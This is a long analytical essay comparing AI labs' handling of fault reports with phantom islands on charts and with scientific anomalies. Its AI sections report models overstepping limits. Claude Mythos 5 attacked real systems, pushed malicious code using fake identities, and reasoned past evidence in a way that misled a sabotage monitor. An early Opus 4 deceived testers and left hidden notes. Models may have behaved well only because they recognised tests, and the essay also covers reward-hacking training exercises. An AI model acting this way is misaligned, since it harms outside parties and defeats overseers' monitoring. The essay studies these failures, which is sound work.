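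Jones wrote to US lawmakers in January 2024. Microsoft told the news site GeekWire that it had investigated and that his techniques did not bypass its safety filters. Even if that was correct, it answered only part of his complaint, because a filter can let harmful images through without being bypassed. In March Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and CNBC reported that ordinary prompts such as "pro-choice" produced disturbing pictures. Microsoft blocked several of those prompts within days, though CNBC found that others still produced violent images. Microsoft had known of the problem for three months, so it probably made the change more because of the publicity than because of any new evidence.

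### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic handled a warning from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, more openly. In spring 2025 Apollo gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 a strong goal and tested whether the model would deceive people to achieve it. The model resorted to deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It forged documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company.

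Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its system card in May 2025 and released a later version of the model. Its stated reason was that the early version obeyed harmful system prompts too readily, a fault Anthropic had noticed itself and traced partly to a training dataset it had accidentally left out. After further training, Anthropic wrote that it had informally confirmed a large improvement on Apollo's concerns.

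The system card reports no second test by Apollo. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI published a study in which the released Opus 4 sometimes acted covertly. They used different tests, so the study does not show how the released model would have scored on the original ones. Anthropic's explanation was plausible and would have been easy to check, since Apollo could have run the same tests on the new version. Instead, readers had to rely on an informal check by Anthropic, which wanted to release the model.

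### The July account of the security-test incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve information hidden on a practice network. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access. But Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

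The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, the version of Anthropic's leading model without cyber safeguards. It published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

According to Forkast, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. An aligned model reliably acts as its makers intend and respects the limits they set. In Anthropic's account, the models attacked real targets because they misidentified them as part of the exercise.

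The operational failure was real. Somebody had given the models false information, and Anthropic still thinks that none of this would have happened on a properly isolated network. But the account also included a claim about the models' motives, and the only evidence for it was what the models had written. The difference matters because a lab can quickly fix a network setting, but a model willing to harm outsiders to finish a task may do so again elsewhere.

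### A second incident without the same excuse

Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an incident of its own. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

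AISI had deliberately connected the models to the internet, so a false statement that they were offline could not explain what Mythos 5 did in AISI's tests. The institute had made other mistakes. Some prompts wrongly ruled out the intended solution, and none told the models to leave outsiders alone. But the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

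Willison found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the fact that the safeguards were off. Those conditions explain how the attacks were possible, but not why one model accounted for nearly all of them. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of the remaining 44. The numbers are small, and weaker models may have been unable to get as far. But the other models had the same connection, so most of the difference must have had another cause.

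Anthropic's first response focused on the testing, telling Axios that the incident showed the need to discuss "how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents" (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). By 31 August its explanation had shifted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) cited motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, though it still partly blamed the test set-up.

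The same post describes a small case in which automated monitors at Anthropic flagged faulty training exercises, some of which rewarded cheating, and human reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms. The faulty exercises therefore stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic suspects that such faults contributed to the incidents, but has not found a single root cause.

On 9 September Anthropic withdrew the central claim of its July account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now saw two alignment problems in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm.

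### Testing the excuse by replay

The claim that Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated implies that it would have stopped if it had known they were real. Investigators can test this by replaying the incident. They take the record up to shortly before the harmful act, change the information in it, and let the model continue from there many times. Another model simulates the outside world's responses, so no real systems are at risk. If the explanation is right, harmful acts should become much rarer when the record shows that the target is real.

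Researchers running a replay also have to check that the model noticed the new information, because unchanged behaviour might only mean that it overlooked a clue. Anthropic measured both awareness and behaviour at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When signs of a real system were added, the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

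The excuse had some merit. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. But a strong suspicion that the system was real had not been enough to stop it. Similarly, a person who fires into a building and stops only on proof that someone is inside is reckless, even if they sincerely hoped it was empty.

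Replays of the other two incidents that Anthropic examined closely gave different results, so the method can support an excuse as well as undermine one.

| Model | Conduct | What it wrote about its target | Result of replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package and entered a security company's database | Part of a simulation | Signs of a real system made no clear difference, but an outright statement stopped the original route |
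| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise | Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped | A replica of the internet, until it realised its mistake | It carried on attacking in most replays |

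Opus 4.7's mistake about permission seems to have influenced its actions, although it was careless not to check. The research model's record looks the most reassuring of the three because the model noticed its error and withdrew. But the replays suggest that this was partly luck, and that the original record alone gives too favorable an impression of the model.

Anthropic also examined where Mythos 5's stated belief had come from. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said this about only 1%. Anthropic then paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers soon after it had settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it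 published the package. The belief seems to have hardened after the decision, so it would not excuse that decision.

Mythos 5 also changed its answers under questioning. When it acknowledged some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. In 56% of these cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or did less in only 7%. Anthropic did not find that the model was aware of misleading anyone, but its reasoning can mislead a monitor either way. When Anthropic tested new software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, the software missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic had drawn much the same conclusion from the same kind of text in July.

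### The AI Security Institute's replay

AISI replayed its own incident and published the results on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) and a longer study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In the longer study, the researchers stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted its harmful code and made up to 16 changes to the summary that a model keeps of its earlier work when a task becomes too long to hold in full. The changes suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the model was on the real internet.

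With about four changes, Mythos 5, when asked directly, said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside its task. But the attack rate was the same however many changes the researchers made, and with all 16 the model attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

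The last figure shows that an explicit prohibition helped a lot. But with only 25 replays, the true rate of disobedience could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would normally appear in the user's instructions rather than in a summary, so the rate might differ in practice.

Anthropic had stopped the original route completely with one clear statement, whereas AISI's many changes made no difference. The placement of the information may explain part of this. In another of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. AISI placed its changes in a long summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns. The two incidents also differed, so the results need not match.

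AISI's study also supports the charge of biased reasoning. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that proved nothing. For example, it took a file meant for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human developers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had just been bad at weighing evidence, some of its errors should have favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models.

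Like Mythos 5, three other Claude models and two from OpenAI frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. This result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

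A replay cannot fully establish a model's motives. It is a simulation, and a model that notices this would correctly think that no real person is at risk. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of these results because the model so often suspected a simulation. A replay also starts from a record in which the model is already well into misbehaving, and models tend to continue what they have begun. A model that answers a direct question correctly may not have been considering that question while it worked. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about its training needed to check this.

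None of these objections fully justifies the original excuse. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause of the attack, correcting it should have reduced the attack rate at least a little. The excuse could hold only if the model disbelieved all 16 corrections while saying it believed them when asked, and in that case a lab could not rely on the model's stated beliefs anyway.

### What the internal tests had missed

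Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged it "roughly comparable" to Opus 4.8 in tests of its behaviour. AISI later put both models through 100 simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and Opus 4.8 did in 8%. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low because it often reached its token limit before finishing, but the gap is still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assessment.

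Both results could still be accurate, because Anthropic's tests had never included a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated and real. The company has since added one. It concedes that it saw no sign of misconduct this severe in its checks before release and that other gaps probably remain.

The improvement in newer models is now disputed. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver harmful code in 0.3% of AISI's exercises, Opus 5 in 1% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic's reconstruction of its incident showed a smaller improvement, with severe misconduct in roughly 30% of runs for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 and 80% for Mythos 5. The size of the remaining problem evidently depends heavily on how the tester builds the scenario.

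Anthropic thinks better alignment training may explain why the newer Claude models behaved well, and found that adding more of it reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares Anthropic's report with AISI's and notes that AISI is less sure. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of AISI's exercises, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

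This time the convenient explanation is that the problem is largely fixed, which is harder to check by replay. Investigators can add evidence that a target is real, but they cannot easily stop a model from suspecting that it is being watched. They would need exercises that the newer models do not recognise as tests, and AISI says it is working on more realistic ones. METR, an independent testing organisation, is reviewing the incidents at both Anthropic and AISI.

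The institute acted before there was agreement about motives. It paused its riskiest security tests in August and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Those precautions make sense whichever explanation is right.

### A false tip that nobody reported

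All these disputes began because somebody noticed a problem, but Anthropic received no complaint about an incident in July 2026, when another of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic found it about two months later and disclosed it on 9 October, in a report on unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. The company called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

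Anthropic could not have learned of the tip by waiting for someone outside the company to report it. Someone who receives an odd message through a public website has little reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's test, and a spam filter may keep anyone from reading it. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had noticed the break-ins, according to Axios.

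When nobody outside the lab can see a fault, the lab has to search its own records, and that search can miss things just as a test can. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It overlooked a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

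## Islands and mountains that stayed on maps

An AI lab with good test results and a field report of a problem is in much the same position as a chart-maker whose chart shows an island where a captain has found open water. The national hydrographic offices that publish sea charts, like a lab's central evaluators, have to decide which source to believe. They have handled such reports for centuries, and some of their errors lasted long after travellers had disproved them. Their disputes are easier to settle in one respect, because an island doesn't move, while a lab may have changed its model since the user complained.

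### Sandy Island, 1876 to 2012

In October 2012, scientists on the Australian research ship Southern Surveyor noticed that their navigation charts showed no island at a spot in the Coral Sea where several scientific data sets and Google Earth showed one. Sandy Island was mapped as about 25 kilometres long and 5 wide, northwest of New Caledonia. When the ship passed the spot, the crew saw only open sea, and the water along their route was at least about 1,300 metres deep.

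*Obituary* (Seton et al., 2013) traces Sandy Island to the whaling ship Velocity, which reported it in 1876. The ship's master described "heavy breakers" and "Sandy Islets", according to International Business Times' *Origins of ‘Sandy Island’ Revealed, Missing Island Case Now Closed*. The first known map to show the island is a British Admiralty chart of 1908, where it appears as a landmass more than 30 kilometres long (The Register, 2012). The chart's makers printed a warning to navigate with caution, because they had compiled the details from many voyages.

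Later ships failed to find the island, so hydrographic offices marked it "ED", for "existence doubtful". Australian surveyors measured depths of 1,488 to 2,353 metres in the area. The French office removed the island from its charts in 1974, and the Australian office in 1985. Both corrections took about a century but came decades before the 2012 voyage.

Sandy Island passed into digital maps when a US mapping agency converted paper charts into a free database of the world's coastlines. GEBCO, an international project that maps the sea floor, also included the island. According to its *“Disappearance” of Sandy Island* (2012), a model of land heights apparently took the island from the coastline database, and GEBCO took it from that model.

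Satellite data sets picked up the island less directly. Software often processes land and water differently, so it starts with a land mask, a grid that labels each point as one or the other. A mask based on the coastline database labelled Sandy Island as land, so the software left out sea temperatures there. The resulting map had an island-shaped gap that looked like an observation from space. A mask with only two labels also cannot record that an island is doubtful, so even a clear "ED" on the original chart would have been lost.

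When newspapers reported the missing island, some scientists argued that it must exist because so many data sets showed it. Within a week, others had compared old maps and data and established that the digital versions had a common source. The underlying satellite images showed no island. According to The Register, a group of radio amateurs had apparently reached the same conclusion in 2000, but the data sets still contained the island 12 years later. After correcting one map, people can correct its copies only if they know where the copies are.

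### Five maps that rest on one sailor

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading such copies can be. Suppose a navigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an island exists. A ship passing the position reports land 90% of the time if the island exists, and 20% of the time if it doesn't, because cloud or floating debris can look like land. The navigator then finds five maps that show the island.

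If the maps record separate sightings by five ships, they are very strong evidence that the island exists. The chance of all five ships reporting land is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, if the island exists, and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, if it doesn't. The odds that it exists are now about 1,845 to 1, a probability above 99.9%. But if four of the map-makers copied the fifth, who relied on one sailor, the navigator has only one sighting. The odds are then 0.9 to 0.2, or 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

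Now a sixth ship reports open water. On the same assumptions, this happens 10% of the time if the island exists and 80% of the time if it doesn't, so the report divides the odds that the island exists by eight. A navigator who counts the earlier reports as five separate witnesses is still 99.6% sure of the island and will probably conclude that the sixth captain was lost. A navigator who knows about the copying now puts the probability at 36%.

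Sightings of an island from five ships may not be fully independent, since captains who carry the same chart may all expect to see land there. Drug regulators have a similar problem when several people report the same patient's reaction. An AI lab can also double-count its own tests. If ten evaluations use the same automated grader, and that grader cannot detect a particular fault, the other nine clean results add little to the first as evidence that the fault is absent.

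### California as an island

Spanish explorers first thought Baja California was an island in the 1530s. Francisco de Ulloa and Hernando de Alarcón corrected the mistake in 1539 and 1540 by sailing up the gulf to its head, where the Colorado River flows in. Published maps then showed a peninsula for about eighty years, according to The Public Domain Review's *Maps Showing California as an Island*.

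The idea that California was an island returned largely through Antonio de la Ascensión, a friar who had sailed up the Pacific coast with Sebastián Vizcaíno in 1602 and 1603. *Nuevos intentos de demarcación geográfica, California como isla* (León-Portilla, 2001) describes Vizcaíno's orders, which forbade the expedition to enter the gulf on the way out, on pain of death. The expedition could have explored the gulf on the way home, but the crews were sick and short of food and sailed straight back. The voyage had not taken Ascensión to the head of the gulf, yet he contradicted two captains who had been there. He may have wanted to weaken England's claim to the mainland by placing Francis Drake's landing on an island, as the Public Domain Review suggests.

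In 1622 a small map on the title page of a Spanish history showed California as an island, while the main map of America in the same book still showed a peninsula. Three years later the English mathematician Henry Briggs published an influential map of North America that also showed an island. A note on it cited a Spanish chart captured by the Dutch, which León-Portilla believes derived from Ascensión's. The David Rumsey Map Center's *California as an Island* describes a Stanford collection of more than 700 maps showing the island. The center partly attributes the island's spread to copying among map-makers who knew little of the region, so a buyer in 1700 could have compared dozens of these maps without finding independent evidence for it.

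New expeditions did not settle whether California was an island. Juan de Oñate's expedition reached the mouth of the Colorado by land in 1605, but a chronicle of the journey written two decades later still described California as an island. Nicolás de Cardona claimed to have sailed up the gulf to 34 degrees north in 1615, about two degrees beyond its real end, and also called California an island.

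The Jesuit missionary Eusebio Kino made several journeys towards the Colorado River between 1698 and 1702 and drew a map showing California joined to the mainland. A Paris printer published it in 1705, but according to Stanford Magazine, people did not believe Kino. The map-maker Herman Moll insisted that California was an island because sailors had come to his office and claimed to have sailed around it, according to RareMaps' *The Map that Ended the Myth of California as an Island*.

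In 1745 the head of the Jesuits in New Spain was still asking the king to find out whether California was an island. The missionary Fernando Consag explored the gulf by boat the next year and again found that it was closed. León-Portilla's *Postreras aportaciones jesuíticas y expansión hacia la Alta California* (2001) notes that two well-known naval officers nevertheless wrote down reasons for doubting this. Ferdinand VI is said to have decreed in 1747 that California was not an island, yet a map apparently made in Japan showed it as one as late as 1865.

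The doubters had an advantage because a strait could be anywhere along the coast. One voyage through it would have proved it existed, but ruling it out required following the shore without missing an opening. Marshes at the river mouth kept Consag's men from landing, so anyone who wanted a strait could still claim it lay behind the marshes.

The French map-maker Guillaume De L'Isle handled the uncertainty better. On a map published in 1700, he left the northern end of the gulf open and drew nothing beyond it, so readers could see where reliable knowledge stopped. A rival copied the idea, which led to a lawsuit. Both men later saw Kino's maps and accepted that California was a peninsula.

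### The Mountains of Kong

Somebody else could easily fill the space De L'Isle had left blank. At the end of the eighteenth century, West Africans told the Scottish traveller Mungo Park about mountains in a powerful kingdom called Kong, according to African History Extra. The geographer James Rennell used such information to map a long mountain range across West Africa. Bassett and Porter (1991) explain in *‘From the Best Authorities’* that the range supported Rennell's theory about the course of the Niger River.

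Rennell thought that the Niger flowed east and ended inland. A continuous range to the south would have kept it from reaching the Gulf of Guinea, so the theory made the mountains plausible, and once they were on the map they seemed to confirm it. In 1830 the brothers Richard and John Lander followed the river to its mouth on the gulf. The mountains were no longer needed to explain the river's course, but map-makers kept drawing them for decades. The French officer Louis-Gustave Binger travelled through the area in the late 1880s and found no such range.

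Bassett and Porter argue that historians have greatly exaggerated the division between an early "decorative" period of map-making and a later "scientific" one, and they reject the idea that these errors came from an age that cared more about decoration than accuracy. Rennell was a serious geographer working from travellers' information, and he erred by going further than that information did. Sandy Island's presence on digital maps suggests that better technology doesn't prevent this kind of error.

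### Reports accepted too easily

Many phantom islands began as travellers' reports that map-makers believed too readily, though these stories are often told as cases of travellers correcting maps. James Burney's *A Chronological History of the Voyages and Discoveries in the South Sea* (1817) has a chapter on Pacific islands that appeared on charts but for which no other record had been found. A 1925 newspaper article in the New Zealand archive Papers Past mentions that people blamed whalers for cluttering the Pacific chart with "vigias", reported shoals whose extent or position was doubtful.

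Moll faced conflicting accounts from sailors and Kino, so a rule that the person on the spot is always right would not have helped him. It would have been more useful to ask what each witness had been in a position to see. Kino could name the places he had reached and provide a map of them. A sailor who had really gone around California should have been able to say where the northern strait was.

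The whaler's report also shows how an observation can change between the witness and the map. Shaun Higgins, a librarian at Auckland Museum, supposes that the crew simply recorded the breakers and sandy islets as a hazard to ships. Somebody later drew a large island. Seton and colleagues suggest that the crew may have seen a raft of pumice, a volcanic rock that floats. Ocean currents carry pumice through the area, and a raft from a 2012 eruption near New Zealand was 463 kilometres long. If so, the crew was right that something was there but wrong about what it was, much as Stella Laurenzo was with Claude Code.

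Expert surveys can also be wrong. A properly equipped survey ship seemed to confirm the existence of the Auroras, supposed islands in the South Atlantic. Jot101's *The Auroras and Other Doubtful Islands* (2014) treats this as the only known case in which such an inspection seemed to confirm an island that did not exist. A chart office that trusted official surveys and ignored ordinary captains would have kept the Auroras on its charts for longer.

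### How charts mark a doubtful danger

Hydrographic offices can chart a reported danger without accepting or rejecting the report. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets common standards for sea charts, provides marks for unconfirmed dangers. The IHO's *Existence Doubtful Definition/Guidance* (2018) quotes the rules then in force.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Rep | A ship or other source has reported the danger, but nobody has confirmed it |
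| PA (position approximate) | Nobody has fixed the position accurately, or the object moves |
| PD (position doubtful) | Reports give several positions, none of them confirmed |
| ED (existence doubtful) | The danger may exist, but nobody has confirmed it |
| SD (sounding doubtful) | The water may be shallower than the chart shows, but the position is certain |

Chartmakers have long used sailors' reports. In March 1875 Captain Chapman of HMS Dido reported a reef extending about two miles from an island in the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu. The commodore of the Australian station sent the information to other captains in a notice reprinted in the New Zealand Gazette's *Hydrographical Corrections*. According to *Reporting*, a chapter in a US navigation manual, mariners today must report dangers such as wrecks, shoals, drifting ice and volcanic activity. Under International Hydrographic Organization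 rules, an office that receives a ship's report of a significant shallow depth should chart it with the mark "Rep", unless other data support it well enough to make the mark unnecessary. A later survey can confirm the depth or lead to its removal from the chart.

The office can add the year, as in "Rep (1973)". According to the rules, an unconfirmed report becomes more dubious with age, especially in busy waters. If hundreds of ships cross a supposed shoal every year without touching it, that is evidence against it. In an empty part of the ocean, fifty years without another report may mean only that nobody went there. Sandy Island was charted far from the main shipping lanes, which helped it stay on maps.

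"Rep" and "ED" mean almost the same thing in these rules, and chart-makers have argued about the difference. Rob Heeley of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose comments appear in IHO's *Existence Doubtful (ED)* (2014), would use "Rep" for a believable wreck reported by a passing ship, and "ED" for a wreck charted at only two metres deep that large vessels had repeatedly crossed. He feared that if a new report were marked "ED", a cruise ship captain might think the charting office considered the danger improbable and sail into it.

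The chairman of the IHO group responsible for chart rules proposed dropping "ED" (existence doubtful) and letting mariners judge how likely each danger was. The group kept both "ED" and "Rep" (reported). In 2018 NOAA proposed a clearer division, with "Rep" for a new danger that nobody has confirmed and "ED" for a charted danger that has been questioned but not disproved. An AI lab could usefully make the same distinction by giving a new complaint that nobody has checked a different label from an old one that several good tests have failed to reproduce.

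The chairman also noted that the marks encourage ships to send further evidence for or against the danger. In spring 2026, an early public notice about Claude Code could have similarly encouraged users to send Anthropic more evidence.

### Why removing a danger takes more evidence

A chart office can add a danger to a chart based on one credible message, but Heeley would wait for a survey or a report from a trusted investigation before removing one. Improved satellite images now make it easier to rule out an island in the open ocean, but Heeley refused to delete a doubtful rock or shoal from the chart of a muddy river without sending somebody to look.

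Islands and rocks that didn't exist stayed on maps partly because ruling them out took so much searching. If the original ship's position could be wrong by 20 nautical miles in any direction, the reported danger could lie anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square nautical miles. A lookout who can spot a low island from five miles away lets a ship search a strip ten miles wide, so the ship must sail at least 126 miles to cover the circle. For a submerged rock visible from only a quarter of a mile, the distance is about 2,500 miles, although a single ship can confirm the rock by finding it once.

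The two errors also do unequal harm. Charting a rock that doesn't exist makes ships take detours, while leaving out a real one can sink them. If a shipwreck would do a thousand times as much damage as all the unnecessary detours, the office should keep the warning until the chance that the rock is real falls below about 1 in 1,000. It can add a warning at the same low probability, which one credible report will easily exceed. So the office applies the same standard of risk to both decisions, even though it asks for much more evidence to delete a warning than to add one.

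This argument applies only to warnings that are easy to heed. It didn't justify drawing California as an island, because a strait on a map encourages ships to sail through it. An explorer could lose a ship or a season looking for the passage, so it was safer to leave the strait off until somebody had found it. A lab's statement that a model is safe for a particular use is more like the strait than a warning about a rock, because people will rely on it. It should therefore need stronger evidence than a warning does.

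Caution can also keep a warning on a map for too long. In a 1940 article excerpted in *50 Years Ago*, Captain G. S. Bryan of the US Navy described Los Jardines, a North Pacific island that charts had shown for more than 400 years. Bryan wrote that there was no island within 200 miles of the charted position, but the chart still marked it "existence doubtful". Chart-makers did not remove Los Jardines until the 1970s, according to *The Man Who Erased Islands From Our Maps* (Moore, 2015).

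The British Admiralty had tried a faster method a century earlier. Its chief hydrographer, Frederick Evans, went through the reports and removed 123 islands from the Pacific chart. The oceanographer Henry Stommel (1984), in *Lost Islands*, dates this revision to 1875. Moore writes that three of the 123 turned out to be real. Evans also left in some islands that didn't exist, including Morrell Island, northwest of Hawaii, which stayed on various maps until the 1920s and on Lufthansa's globes into the 1980s.

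Removing 120 phantom islands made the chart much more useful, and an error rate of about 2.4% seems good for a man working largely from old reports. Whether it was good enough depends on where the three real islands he removed were and how many ships passed them at night. The Admiralty could restore an island as soon as somebody reported it again, but the first ship to come across it would have had no warning from the chart.

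## How scientists have treated observations that contradicted theory

Scientists often have no direct way to check an anomaly, an observation that contradicts accepted theory, because their instruments and calculations depend on theories too. A hydrographic office can settle many disputes by sending a ship to look, but scientists without such a check have to guess where the mistake lies before they know what to examine.

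### Why a failed prediction does not identify the mistake

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that nobody can test a physical theory by itself. A prediction follows from a theory only with the help of further assumptions, such as that the instrument works and the observer has read it correctly. If the prediction turns out false, then the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone can't determine which. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to everything a person believes. He argued that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

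A lab that still trusts its test after a user reports a problem makes no logical error, because the user's settings could always be the cause. The lab needs evidence to judge whether they probably are.

Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers saw a planet stray from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity and had to decide whether the theory or some other assumption was wrong. When the planet was Uranus, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory but dropped the assumption that all the planets were known. In 1846 he calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier also proposed an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, to explain Mercury's motion, but nobody found it. In this case Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's motion in 1915.

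Most astronomers lived with the Mercury problem for decades. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, defended that habit in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that every theory has some discrepancies, that ordinary research resolves most of them, and that a scientist who stopped to examine each one would get little done. He thought an anomaly becomes serious when it calls the theory's basic assumptions into question, blocks a practical use, or remains unsolved after years of work by the field's best scientists. Even then, scientists seldom abandon a theory until they have another to replace it.

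The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted a stricter test. He divided a theory into a hard core, which its supporters won't give up, and a protective belt of assumptions they can adjust. An adjustment is progressive if it predicts something new that turns out to be true, as the one that led to the discovery of Neptune did. A theory degenerates when its supporters only invent excuses after each failure. By this standard, Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 had mistaken real systems for simulated ones was a respectable defence, because it made a prediction that replays could test. The results mostly contradicted it.

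Lakatos did not specify how long scientists should stick with a degenerating research programme. His critic Paul Feyerabend objected that such a programme can recover, so scientists can't use Lakatos's standard to decide when to give up. An AI lab has less time than an astronomer, because people may be getting hurt while it waits.

### Seven responses to an anomaly

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, list seven ways people respond to data that contradict their theories. They found the same responses among scientists, other adults and schoolchildren.

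| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Palaeontologists held a conference on mass extinctions without mentioning iridium, although Luis Alvarez, whose team had found the metal and taken it as evidence of a meteor impact, was there |
| Reject the data | Most astronomers at first blamed Galileo's telescope for what he saw through it |
| Exclude the data from the theory's field | For decades, biologists, chemists and physicists could each treat the jittering of tiny particles in water as somebody else's problem |
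| Hold the data in abeyance | Astronomers assumed that Newton's theory would one day account for Mercury |
| Reinterpret the data | Some scientists accepted Alvarez's iridium but argued that it had seeped down from the limestone above |
| Change a minor part of the theory | An opponent of Galileo accepted the mountains on the moon but enclosed them in a perfectly smooth, invisible crystal sphere |
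| Change the core of the theory | Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a supposed substance released in burning, went over to Lavoisier's oxygen theory one by one |

In *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*, Chinn and Brewer (1998) tested the list of seven responses and added an eighth, which is to remain unsure whether the data are valid.

AI companies have responded in several of these ways. Microsoft came close to exclusion when it referred Shane Jones's complaint about Copilot Designer to OpenAI. Anthropic's first account of the Mythos 5 break-in was a reinterpretation, because the company accepted that the event happened but disputed what it meant.

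Any of these responses to a contradictory observation can be right. The physicist Richard Muller, whom Chinn and Brewer quote, estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great discovery will be correct 95% of the time. But that scientist will also miss every real discovery. A lab that dismissed every alarming report could be right just as often, but it would miss every real fault those reports described.

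Experiments suggest that people are too quick to blame the data when it contradicts their views. In an experiment by the psychologist Michael Gorman, participants had to discover a rule and knew that any result had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often assumed that the results contradicting their hypothesis were the wrong ones. In another study, participants read a report that caffeine causes disease, and heavy coffee drinkers found more flaws in its methods than light drinkers did. Central evaluators who know that many complaints are mistaken are in a similar position to Gorman's participants.

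Data are harder to dismiss when they come from a credible source and allow only one interpretation. Answering objections in advance also helps. After discovering X-rays, Wilhelm Röntgen spent eight weeks secretly running experiments to rule out every objection he could think of. Laboratories around the world then repeated his results within months.

### Stones that fell from the sky

In 1769 the French Academy of Sciences received three "thunderstones" from independent sources. Several workers had seen one fall near Lucé. The Academy's historian remarked on how alike the stones were, but in 1772 the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues analysed one and concluded that it had not come from the sky. They added that "true physicists" had always doubted such things. *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies* (Westrum, 1978) uses the dispute to study how reports from ordinary people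 reach scientists.

The same scientists readily accepted fireballs, which are meteors on their way down. Fireballs are visible over thousands of square miles, so scientists saw them too. Only people close by see a stone land, and those witnesses were usually farm workers or shepherds. Westrum does not treat the scientists' doubts as foolish, because they could not check such accounts and many supposed thunderstones were ordinary rocks.

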